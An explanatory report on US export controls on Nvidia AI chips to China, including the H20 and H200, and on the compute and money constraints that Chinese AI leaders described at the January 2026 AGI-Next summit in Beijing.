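# Export controls, the Nvidia H200 and the chipmaking limits Chinese AI leaders cited at AGI-Next in January 2026

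## Background: AI chips and the American controls on them up to late 2025

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a license from their government to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Washington has rewritten the rules several times since, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let the chip designer Nvidia sell Chinese customers its H200, a far more powerful chip than any it could offer them until then. On 10 January 2026, leading Chinese AI researchers told the AGI-Next summit in Beijing that shortages of computing power and chipmaking machines were holding their companies back.

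### Compute and the chips that supply it

AI researchers call this computing power compute. They measure it in chips or in operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Labs use compute for training and inference. In training, computers process huge quantities of text, code or images and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model for users, and every answer requires more arithmetic. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a machine can do many of these multiplications at the same time. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for this parallel work.

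One chip is far too slow to train a large model. The H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers, performs about 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and has 96 gigabytes of memory, according to a reseller's listing found by the computing news site Tom's Hardware. When the US government tried to restrict exports of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, it set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). That threshold gives a sense of how much computation a leading model takes. A single H20 running at full speed would need about 10,700 years to perform that many operations. Ten thousand of them would need nearly 13 months, and longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

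Large models also need many chips because of the memory they take up. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it takes eleven H20s just to hold it. The chips have to work on the model together and keep exchanging partial results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

Good links between chips also let a company make up for weak chips by using more of them, up to a point. In a letter opposing chip sales, the House Select Committee on China (2025) pointed out that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms Nvidia's NVL72 but uses more than five times as many chips. The committee was arguing for a position, but the chip counts, 384 and 72, are in the product names. It argued that what matters for a country as a whole is total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each.

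Nvidia, an American company, has sold three successive generations of AI chips, named Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Hopper dates from 2022 and includes the H100, the H200 and the much weaker H20. By the autumn of 2025, Blackwell had replaced Hopper as Nvidia's main AI chip line. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress put Hopper revenue at about $2 billion in a quarter when the data center business took in $51 billion. She said the latest version of Blackwell had trained models five times as fast as Hopper in an industry benchmark. Nvidia (2026) announced with its August 2026 results that Rubin was in full production.

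Nvidia designs its chips and uses contract manufacturers to make them, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The Chinese telecoms and electronics company Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, a domestic alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei depends on a Chinese contract manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), to make advanced chips in China.

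### How a chip control works

An export control requires a company to get a license from its government before it sends listed technology to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also control goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 it applied the rule to any firm that used such tools to produce chips for Huawei, including a manufacturer in Taiwan.

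A license requirement can amount to a formality or a ban, depending on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications. Under case-by-case review, BIS judges each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, it starts from a refusal, and the applicant must show why its sale should be an exception. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) contains both policies: a presumption of denial for supplies to Chinese-owned advanced chip factories in China, and case-by-case review for factories there owned by multinationals. BIS made clear in 2023 that officials can approve a sale even under a presumption of denial, so a president can let a chip through without taking it off the control list.

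The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities the US government judges contrary to American national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to supply them even with many goods that others in China can buy freely. Huawei and SMIC are both on the list. Because it works by name instead of by technology, companies can restructure to avoid its restrictions. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. BIS did not list the new owner's company, the Congressional Research Service notes, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers.

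To control chips by technology, BIS needs a measure of how powerful a chip is. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP): the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it does them on. Bit length is the count of binary digits in each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so a chip has a different speed for each length, and the multiplication puts those speeds on one scale. For the H20:

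296 (trillion 8-bit operations per second) × 8 = 2,368

The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, and 148 × 16 is again 2,368. When the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts. *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a research note from the bank MUFG, rounds the H20's figure to 2,400 and lists the H200's as 15,800, between six and seven times as much.

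### The controls from 2022 to November 2025

Nvidia traces its export-control problems to August 2022, when the US government imposed license requirements on its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100. General rules followed on 7 October 2022, and the part covering AI chips took effect two weeks later. BIS said it wanted to keep China's military from using such chips to develop weapons, including nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. The rules also restricted sales of chipmaking machines.

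Under these first rules, BIS checked whether a chip's TPP reached 4,800 and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia complied by slowing the links between its chips without reducing their computing performance. The A800 and H800, which it made for China, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it changed the test a year after the first rules.

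The new rules came out on 17 October 2023 and took effect a month later. BIS dropped link speed and brought in performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimeters. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains the reasoning. Officials worried that Chinese firms would buy weaker chips in larger numbers, so they wanted a lower TPP threshold. But a threshold of 1,600 on its own would also have caught discontinued data center chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density separates new, efficient designs from old ones. For data center chips bound for China, the result was this:

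| TPP | Performance density | Requirement from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | full license, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | full license, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | notice to BIS and an expedited license |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | notice to BIS and an expedited license |
| anything lower | | no license under the chip rules |

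BIS also extended the controls to 43 more countries and required a license for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. This was meant to stop Chinese firms from filling data centers abroad with chips they could not import. A Chinese company could still pay a foreign cloud provider, even an American one, to use the same chips, and CSET expected Washington to take that up next.

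Nvidia responded to the new thresholds with three more chips for China, the most important being the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400. A chip with that score also needs more than 740 square millimeters of silicon, which is very large, to stay out of the fourth row of the table. Nvidia already had a chip that large, the H100, and reduced its number of working cores, which lowers both TPP and density. The research firm SemiAnalysis described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line".

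Nvidia did not cut the H20's memory bandwidth, which is 4 terabytes a second. Bandwidth often matters most for inference, because a model has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes. SemiAnalysis estimated that one of Nvidia's chips for China would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell there. Because TPP measures only arithmetic, a chip could score low enough to need no license and be a poor choice for training, but still be excellent for serving users.

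The Biden administration tried twice more to close gaps in the controls before it left office. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips across most of the world and limited Chinese customers' access to foreign cloud services. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, including its limits on cloud access.

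On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 to China, NBC Miami reported. AMD's MI308 also required one. This time the rule took memory into account, covering any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) connected the decision to a fear that Chinese buyers would use H20s to build supercomputers. Nvidia eventually wrote down $4.5 billion for inventory and supply contracts it no longer had a use for.

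The effective ban lasted until the summer. The government issued the first H20 licenses in July according to Fortune (2025), or in August according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Officials said they expected at least 15% of the revenue from licensed sales in return. They never wrote this into a regulation, and it may not have been lawful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licenses.

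Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, less than a thousandth of its revenue. Kress said that large orders had "never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Political pressure now came from Beijing as well as Washington. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that might let outsiders track a chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that there were any. In September the same regulator effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia has since reported that the Chinese government encouraged companies to buy from domestic suppliers and discouraged them from buying Nvidia's data center chips, including those designed to comply with American rules.

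It is unclear why Beijing turned away a chip that Chinese companies had been buying. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the security complaint might have been a way to bargain for technical disclosures and better chips. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy*, a survey of Chinese commentary, found a simpler worry about dependence, since Chinese firms had built systems around the H20 and Washington had cut off the supply without warning in April. Beijing may have had both motives. Either way, the collapse in H20 sales is weak evidence of how much compute Chinese labs needed, because their government was telling them not to buy the chip.

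In November 2025 Nvidia was forecasting no data center chip sales to China. A Chinese company that wanted more compute could buy American chips if both governments allowed it, rent time on them in data centers outside China, or use chips made in China.

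## What the AGI-Next speakers said about chips

The AGI-Next Frontier Summit took place in Beijing on Saturday, 10 January 2026, a month after President Trump's offer of the H200. The Chinese government had not yet decided whether Chinese companies could accept the offer, and some of the people who would have used the chips were at the summit. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Tsinghua University's Beijing Key Laboratory of Foundation Models organized the event with Zhipu, an AI company that grew out of the university and had listed its shares in Hong Kong that week. Tang Jie, who brought the speakers together, is a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's founder and chief scientist.

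Tang, Yang Zhilin and Lin Junyang gave talks. Yang runs Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Lin, often called Justin Lin in English-language reports, is the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models. Li Guangmi then moderated a panel with Tang, Lin, Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher whom Tencent had named its chief AI scientist in December. Yao joined by video. DeepSeek sent nobody, apparently because its staff were busy finishing a new model.

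There are three English versions of the discussion, and their differences in wording are sometimes significant. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of a 40-page Chinese transcript. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* covers only the panel and condenses the answers. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) is the longest and reads like a machine translation.

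The panel mostly discussed how AI companies were specializing, what the next technical breakthrough might be, and agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). Chips hardly came up until the last topic, when Li asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what would have to happen first. Most of the speakers' remarks on chips were answers to this question about obstacles.

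### The odds, and what they depend on

Lin called it a dangerous question because speakers at such an occasion are not supposed to pour cold water on everything. He then said that American compute might exceed "ours" by one to two orders of magnitude (10 to 100 times), but gave no source for the estimate. He seems to have been comparing countries, since in ChinaTalk's account he refers to US compute "overall".

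Lin put more weight on how the two sides used their compute. He said OpenAI and its American rivals devoted a huge amount of it to research on next-generation models, while "delivery", or serving existing customers, used up the vast majority of Alibaba's. When Li pressed him for a number, Lin said 20% and added that this was already very optimistic.

Lin had given an older example of the same shortage in a talk earlier that day. Qwen's smallest models were first used for testing. The team could not run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it used one with 1.8 billion and only later thought of releasing it.

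Lin did see some advantage in a shortage of chips, because it forces a lab to tune its algorithms and hardware to each other, which a lab with plenty of chips has little incentive to do. He hoped that Chinese companies might go further and design a model and a chip together, though Alibaba had already missed one chance to do so. In 2021 its chip team asked him whether models would still be Transformers (the design behind most large language models) in three years, the time the team needed to bring out a chip. He told them he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Five years later he was still there, models were still Transformers, and he regretted not having pushed the chip team harder.

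Lin left Alibaba in March 2026. Some observers suspected that new commercial targets for the model team had driven him and a colleague out. Alibaba replied that it had never judged the team by commercial measures such as daily users, according to eHangzhou's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (2026).

Yao was much more hopeful. He thought the probability of a Chinese leader was "quite high", because Chinese companies quickly reproduce whatever others have shown to be possible and often improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles. The first condition he named was a breakthrough in lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. He said China already had the electricity and the infrastructure, and that its main bottlenecks were production capacity, especially lithography, and the software ecosystem, the tools and code developers need to get good performance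 out of a chip.

Lin was talking about the compute his lab had that month, while Yao was talking about whether China could make its own chips. Yao introduced the subject with "If compute ultimately becomes the bottleneck", which left open whether compute was already the bottleneck for Chinese companies in January 2026. The "if" is in both ChinaTalk and Wallstreetcn, so a translator probably didn't add it.

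Tang's best-known remark, made in his talk, was that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". He had just shown a leaderboard on which Chinese companies held nearly all of the top five places among open models, those whose parameters anyone can download. He warned the audience not to take much comfort from it, because American models were mostly closed. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service, so a ranking of open models leaves out the strongest American competition. The remark wasn't about chips, and it explains why the gap is easy to underestimate but not what causes it.

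On the panel, Tang said the gap in chips between companies and universities had narrowed. A year or two earlier, companies had ten thousand GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells) and a university had one or none. By the start of 2026, the difference was perhaps tenfold. He also doubted that ever more compute was the best way forward. He thought scaling still worked but was the "dumbest" method, and said a company could spend one or two billion on it for a very small return. (Geopolitechs gives the sum in dollars; the other two versions give no currency.) He wanted labs to measure how much intelligence they gained for each unit of investment. If he is right that the returns are shrinking, a given shortfall in compute will hold Chinese labs back less in future than it has so far.

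Yang Zhilin did not join the panel, and he did not complain about chips in his talk. He said that Kimi had scored higher than OpenAI's model on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions. Much of the rest of the talk was about efficiency, including a training method that reached the same result with half the data. Wallstreetcn's summary presents this as a way to cope with limited computing power. Yang's own reason was that the internet is running out of good text to train on.

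### Who brought up export controls

No speaker mentions American export controls or the H200 in any of the three transcripts. But Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) says the speakers cited US export controls on chips as a constraint on innovation, and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* makes the same claim about "executives". Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) uses quotations from Lin, taken from Bloomberg, that are about compute and delivery. Every sentence about export controls in the article is the outlet's own, although its full headline presents Lin as explaining why the controls give America an edge.

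Most likely the reporters made the link to export controls themselves. Liu does so openly in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, where he describes the controls in his own voice and quotes an outside consultant, Paul Triolo, on their effects. It's possible, but seems unlikely, that someone raised the subject and an editor cut it, or that a speaker mentioned it to a reporter offstage. It would have come up most naturally in the answers to Li's last question, and the three versions largely agree on those answers. Neither Semafor nor The Decoder quotes anybody on export controls.

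It is reasonable to link the shortage to the export controls. Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China since 2022, as everyone in the room would have known, and Yao's worry about lithography is hard to understand without that background. But the transcripts don't support citing the speakers as evidence that the controls, rather than something else, caused the shortage.

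Lin may instead have been describing a shortage of money, and translations of his remarks differ on this. ChinaTalk and Wallstreetcn quote him as calling his side "relatively constrained", while Bloomberg has "stretched thin". Reuters, in a report Asharq Al-Awsat ran as *China Is Closing in on US Technology Lead Despite Constraints*, has "relatively strapped for cash" and attributes the American advantage in compute to heavy investment in infrastructure. Lin's contrast between rich and poor innovators fits a shortage of money about as well as a shortage of chips. The difference matters for the H200 decision because a license to buy the chip helps a lab that has money but can't find chips, and does much less for a lab that can't afford them.

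### Obstacles other than chips

Yao named lithography first but spent more of his answer on other things, including the market for business software. Earlier in the panel, he had said that many Americans will pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly worse one costs $50 or $20, because checking the weaker model's work takes extra effort. In his example, an employee who earns $200,000 a year has ten tasks to do each day. A very strong model might get eight or nine right and a weaker one five or six, but the employee doesn't know which ones the weaker model got wrong. Yao said that selling to businesses inside China was very difficult, and that many Chinese teams went abroad to find customers.

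Lin had noticed the same thing from the supplier's side. In the Geopolitechs version, he recalls American companies that sell access to models telling him how much their customers used the models for coding. Demand on that scale had not appeared in China. Yang Qiang also said Chinese companies were reluctant to pay, although he expected that to change.

None of them connected this to compute, but paying customers are one source of money for chips. Investors are another, and both are scarcer in China. Jenny Xiao, a venture capitalist whom Liu interviewed, said neither Chinese consumers nor Chinese businesses pay for software. She added that companies such as Zhipu were burning through cash and went public early because it was the easiest way to raise more.

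Yao said a shortage of people willing to take large risks was a more important obstacle than chips or customers. Chinese researchers, he said, preferred problems that someone had already shown to be solvable. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is very hard, but once OpenAI and others had proved that it worked, Chinese teams were confident they could master it within months. He saw much less appetite for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as giving a model long-term memory or letting it go on learning after its training ends. He also thought Chinese labs paid too much attention to leaderboards, and he praised DeepSeek for caring less about them. Some of the difference might be a matter of time, since OpenAI had started in 2022 and Chinese labs a year later.

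Lin agreed that Americans were bolder. He said wealthy Americans had put money into early electric cars even though the roofs leaked and people died in accidents, and he didn't believe wealthy Chinese would have done the same. He and Tang both thought younger Chinese researchers were more willing to take risks than older ones.

Yao and Lin both said that Chinese labs did too little research on unproven ideas. Yao blamed caution, while Lin said that customers were using up the compute such research would need. Either could be true without the other. Researchers willing to take risks still need spare chips to test their ideas, and a cautious lab might use any extra chips on safe projects. The shortage may also make labs more cautious, because a failed experiment wastes a larger share of their compute when they have less of it. The panelists didn't discuss how the two explanations were related.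 Tang came closest when he said the government could help give people like Lin more time for creative work, but Li, the moderator, was the one who called for more compute, at the close of the panel.

### "Closing in" or "widening"

Reuters reported in its headline that China was closing in on the American technology lead. A day later, Semafor reported in its headline that Chinese AI leaders were warning that the lead was growing. Semafor also cited one analyst's suggestion that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to allow H200 purchases. *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026), written for the Chinese business publication Caixin, opens with the move from chatbots to agents and barely mentions chips. Of the three articles, its emphasis is closest to how the speakers spent the day.

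The Reuters and Semafor headlines contradict each other less than they seem to. Tang was talking about the gap in January 2026 and Yao about where things might be by 2029 or 2031, so their views are compatible. But both headlines go further than the speakers did. Nobody in the transcripts said that China was already closing in, and Reuters wrote in its first sentence only that China "can" narrow the gap. Reuters also credited Lin with saying that scarcity had spurred Chinese researchers to design algorithms and hardware together. In the transcripts, he says that scarcity forces labs to tune their software to the machines they have, and he describes joint design of models and chips as a hope for the future.

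Semafor reported that officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu all cautioned that China's AI sector lacked the resources to rival OpenAI and Anthropic. The report stated as fact what Tang had said only "might" be true, and it presented one speaker's remark as a warning from several. Yao, the Tencent speaker, had called the chance of a Chinese leader quite high.

Reports of Lin's 20% estimate also differ. All three transcripts give exactly 20%, but Business Today and The Decoder have "less than 20 percent", and Liu quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent", so Lin may have used both expressions. Business Today also narrowed the question to whether a Chinese company could leapfrog the leaders through fundamental breakthroughs, whereas Li had asked who would be in front. Wallstreetcn's summary attributes the estimate to several leading figures, but Lin is the only person in its transcript who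 gives a number.

"Pessimism" fairly describes Lin's answer and Tang's remark about the gap, but not the views of Yao, Yang Zhilin or Yang Qiang. Yang Qiang expected Chinese consumer products to flourish and business products to catch up quickly. Even Lin's estimate is less gloomy than it looks, because he gave a Chinese company a 20 percent chance of being first in the world while believing that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute. Someone who thought compute alone decides who leads would have named a much lower number. According to Geopolitechs, Li then asked Lin whether the widening compute gap frightened him. Lin replied that nobody in the field could let themselves be afraid, and that he could accept not being the best in the world as long as Qwen's models were useful to people.

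## How a shortage of compute slows an AI lab

Lin complained that Alibaba's customers left his team too little compute for research. Every AI lab has to divide its compute among inference, final training runs and experiments. Each final training run produces a model the lab will release. Experiments include testing ideas on small models, generating artificial training data and training models that the lab never releases.

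### Why research suffers first

Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only 9.6% of it on final runs. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Zhipu, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. These percentages are rough, because Denain and Wu had to work out the cost of each run from the model's size and a likely hourly price for chips. But experiments and other research clearly cost all three companies several times as much as the final runs.

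When compute runs short, experiments are also the easiest thing to cut. Customers notice at once if a service slows down, and without a final training run there is no new model to sell, but nobody outside the lab notices a canceled experiment. The harm comes months later, when the next model lacks an improvement the lab never had the chance to find.

Suppose one lab has 100 units of compute and spends half on research, including both final runs and experiments, and half on serving customers. Another lab has 10 units and must spend 80% of them on serving customers. The first lab has 10 times as much compute in total but 25 times as much for research, 50 units compared with 2. If customer demand then rises by 10% at both labs before either can get more chips, they must take compute from research to meet it. The larger lab's research compute falls by 10%, from 50 units to 45, while the smaller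 lab's falls by 40%, from 2 units to 1.2.

The larger lab in the example is realistic. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry and published Denain and Wu's estimates. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, so research made up 60% of the total.

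The 80% for the smaller lab is a guess at what Lin meant, since he gave no percentage. In the second half of ChinaTalk's two-part study *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated that China as a whole needed about 431,000 H100-equivalents for inference and 128,000 for training, so inference took 77%. An H100-equivalent is the amount of computing that can do the same arithmetic as one Nvidia H100 chip. Corvino said much of his estimate was guesswork. His inference figure also includes surveillance and the systems that recommend videos and products, which don't obviously compete with a team like Lin's for compute.

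The two start-ups don't fit Lin's description. According to Epoch AI's figures, research took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% of Zhipu's in the first half of the year. They had few customers to serve, with revenue over those periods of $53 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Zhipu. Both gave research a larger share than Anthropic did, so their gap with Anthropic was about a third smaller in research compute than in total compute, the opposite of the invented example. Lin's explanation suits a company like Alibaba, which has a large cloud business and many customers. MiniMax and Zhipu had very little compute for research because their totals were so small, even though most of it went to research. If their models become popular, they may run into Lin's problem as well.

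### Ten times or a hundred

Lin put the American advantage in compute at a factor of 10 to 100. Country-level estimates published later in 2026 support the lower end of that range.

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in the world's leading AI chips, and five American companies owned over 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese share excludes smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. A later count, summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, included chips made in China and used customs records to work out where chips had ended up since 2022. By that count, 72% of the computing power was in the United States and about 10% was in China.

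In the first half of ChinaTalk's study, Aqib Zakaria estimated that Chinese companies could use computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 900,000 of these H100-equivalents were Chinese-made, 460,000 were legal imports and 450,000 were smuggled. The largest part, roughly a million, was rented abroad, and he called it "the mother of all uncertainties". Corvino's study of demand also reached 2.8 million, but the match is limited confirmation because his total depends on the assumption that only 20% of China's chips were working at any moment. If he had assumed 30%, his total would have been 1.9 million.

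The gap between individual labs is wider, as the last two rows of this table show:

| Comparison | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, end of 2025 | over 70% of world total (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 times |
| Chips by location, since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% | about 7 times |
| Chips including smuggled and rented ones | about 14 million H100-equivalents | 2.8 million | about 5 times |
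| Research compute spending, OpenAI and Zhipu | $5 billion | $216 million | 23 times |
| Research compute spending, OpenAI and MiniMax | $5 billion | $141 million | 35 times |

The 14 million in the third row is 70% of a world total of 20 million, and some of the chips that Chinese companies rent may be counted in both columns. The last two rows probably understate the gap, because OpenAI's spending is for 2024 and the Chinese figures run into 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled during 2025, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the roughly 1 million Epoch AI counts as owned in China, but less than Zakaria's 2.8 million. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions another estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

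Lin seems to have been comparing countries, in which case "two orders of magnitude" was an exaggeration. His range is about right for a comparison between a Chinese start-up and OpenAI.

### Too few chips or too little money

Chinese companies might have less compute because they can't buy the chips or because they can't afford them. Capital spending gives some idea of how much money matters. UBS analysts, cited in MEXC's *Top China AI researchers say the tech gap with the U.S. is growing* (2026), estimated that China's biggest internet companies spent about $57 billion on capital investments in 2025, roughly a tenth of what American companies spent. Much of the money, but not all of it, went to AI.

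The ratio may have been a little smaller. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected AI investment of the largest American cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says their capital spending had been growing by about 70% a year. Those figures imply around $410 billion for 2025, seven times the Chinese figure. UBS's ratio may be higher because it counted more American companies.

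The American lead in spending is about as large as the American lead in chips, but export controls could still explain part of the chip gap because they affect spending too. Companies have little reason to build a data center without good chips to fill it. The controls also reduce how much computing power each dollar buys if a buyer has to pay a smuggler or settle for a chip that is harder to use. National totals can't separate these effects from a lack of money.

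MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud providers. At $2 an hour for a chip, within the range Denain and Wu assumed, its $141 million would keep about 8,000 chips running for a year. Without export controls, the same money might rent better chips, but far fewer than OpenAI's 1.7 million. MiniMax also couldn't easily raise the money to close that gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference, according to a Stanford report cited in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). The investment figures exclude public money, which matters more in China.

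Alibaba is far richer. It planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to the House Select Committee on China. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, but Alibaba's budget could still buy a great many chips. Export controls are therefore a more serious obstacle for a company of this size. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so a shipment of that size would roughly double Zakaria's total for China.

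Even then, money would be a limit. If the big internet companies had spent their entire $57 billion on three million H200s, they would have had $19,000 for each chip and nothing left for buildings, power or staff. Chan blames both the controls and a lack of capital, and says that start-ups suffer most. The company figures fit that view. Start-ups are probably limited more by money, and the big companies more by access to chips.

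### Doing more with less

As Lin said, a shortage pushes labs to get more out of the chips they have. Chan says efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese labs than at American ones, "largely out of necessity". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that a shortage may encourage a lab to gamble on unusual ideas, because a failed run costs a rich lab many times more. Scarcity could instead make Chinese labs cautious. Both could happen if labs take risks with designs that might save compute and avoid risks elsewhere.

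Perhaps the most important of these designs is the mixture-of-experts model. Its designers divide much of the model into separate blocks, called experts, and for each token (a word or part of a word) the model uses only a few of them. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion at a time. The usual rule of thumb for training compute is six operations for each parameter in use and each token of training text. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, applied it to LongCat's 35 trillion tokens:

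6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

If the model used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, training would have taken 3.4 × 10^26 operations, 33 times as many. The real saving is smaller, because Meituan would otherwise have trained a smaller conventional model of similar ability. The design also saves no memory, since the chips have to hold every expert in case the next token needs it.

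Other designs reduce the computation needed for attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the ones before it. In a document of 100,000 tokens, the last token requires 100,000 comparisons in every layer of the model. If the model first picked out, say, the 2,000 most relevant tokens, it would make 98% fewer comparisons, although choosing the tokens also takes some computation. DeepSeek developed a method of this kind called DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which Zhipu has adopted. Moonshot has a different design for texts of up to a million tokens. Chan calls its savings dramatic but doesn't quantify them. The savings depend on the length of the text and matter most for agents that have to refer to a long history of their work.

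Labs can also use shorter numbers, which chips process faster. DeepSeek trains its models largely in an 8-bit format, and Moonshot went down to 4 bits for Kimi K2 Thinking. A model with a trillion parameters fits on six H20s at 4 bits, compared with eleven at 8 bits. But shorter numbers are less precise, and Chan cites research in which very short ones made models worse.

Rich labs can also use all these methods. If both labs in the invented example halve the compute an experiment needs, the larger lab can do work that would have taken 100 units and the smaller lab can do work that would have taken 4, so the gap is still 25 times. Chinese labs publish many of their methods, which makes them easy to copy, and American labs and chipmakers are working on 4-bit formats of their own. Epoch AI also points out that finding new methods takes experiments, and rich labs can run more of them. Some inventions,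 including the Transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

More efficient serving is a partial exception. Suppose both labs halve the compute they need to answer customers while demand stays the same. The larger lab frees 25 units and has 75 for research. The smaller lab frees 4 and has 6, three times as much as before, and the ratio between their research compute falls from 25 to 12.5. A lab in Lin's position may therefore gain more from running models with less compute than from training them with less. But demand seldom stays the same. Axios reported in April 2026 that use of AI was growing faster than its costs were falling. If customers respond to the saving by using twice as much, the smaller lab again has only 2 units for research.

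Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the output of a better one, favors the lab that is behind. That lab can learn from a rival's expensive model, while the leader has no better model to learn from. The results depend on the size of the model being trained. In figures collected by Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while models trained on its output scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation might cut the compute a lab needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It expected a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute to stay behind even if it used every method available.

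### Paying in engineers' time

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, an American policy institute, visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He calls the scarcity of compute "a managed condition rather than a crisis" in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Chinese labs still wanted more advanced chips, but they had reorganized their work around the shortage.

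Graylin says one drawback of this was the engineering time they spent adapting their models to Chinese chips. For example, Cunningham describes how Meituan trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips with little memory by splitting the job among them in six different ways and inventing an extra method for one especially large part of the model. A count of H100-equivalents doesn't include this work. The engineers would otherwise be testing new ideas, so a lab short of chips can lose research time as well as research compute.

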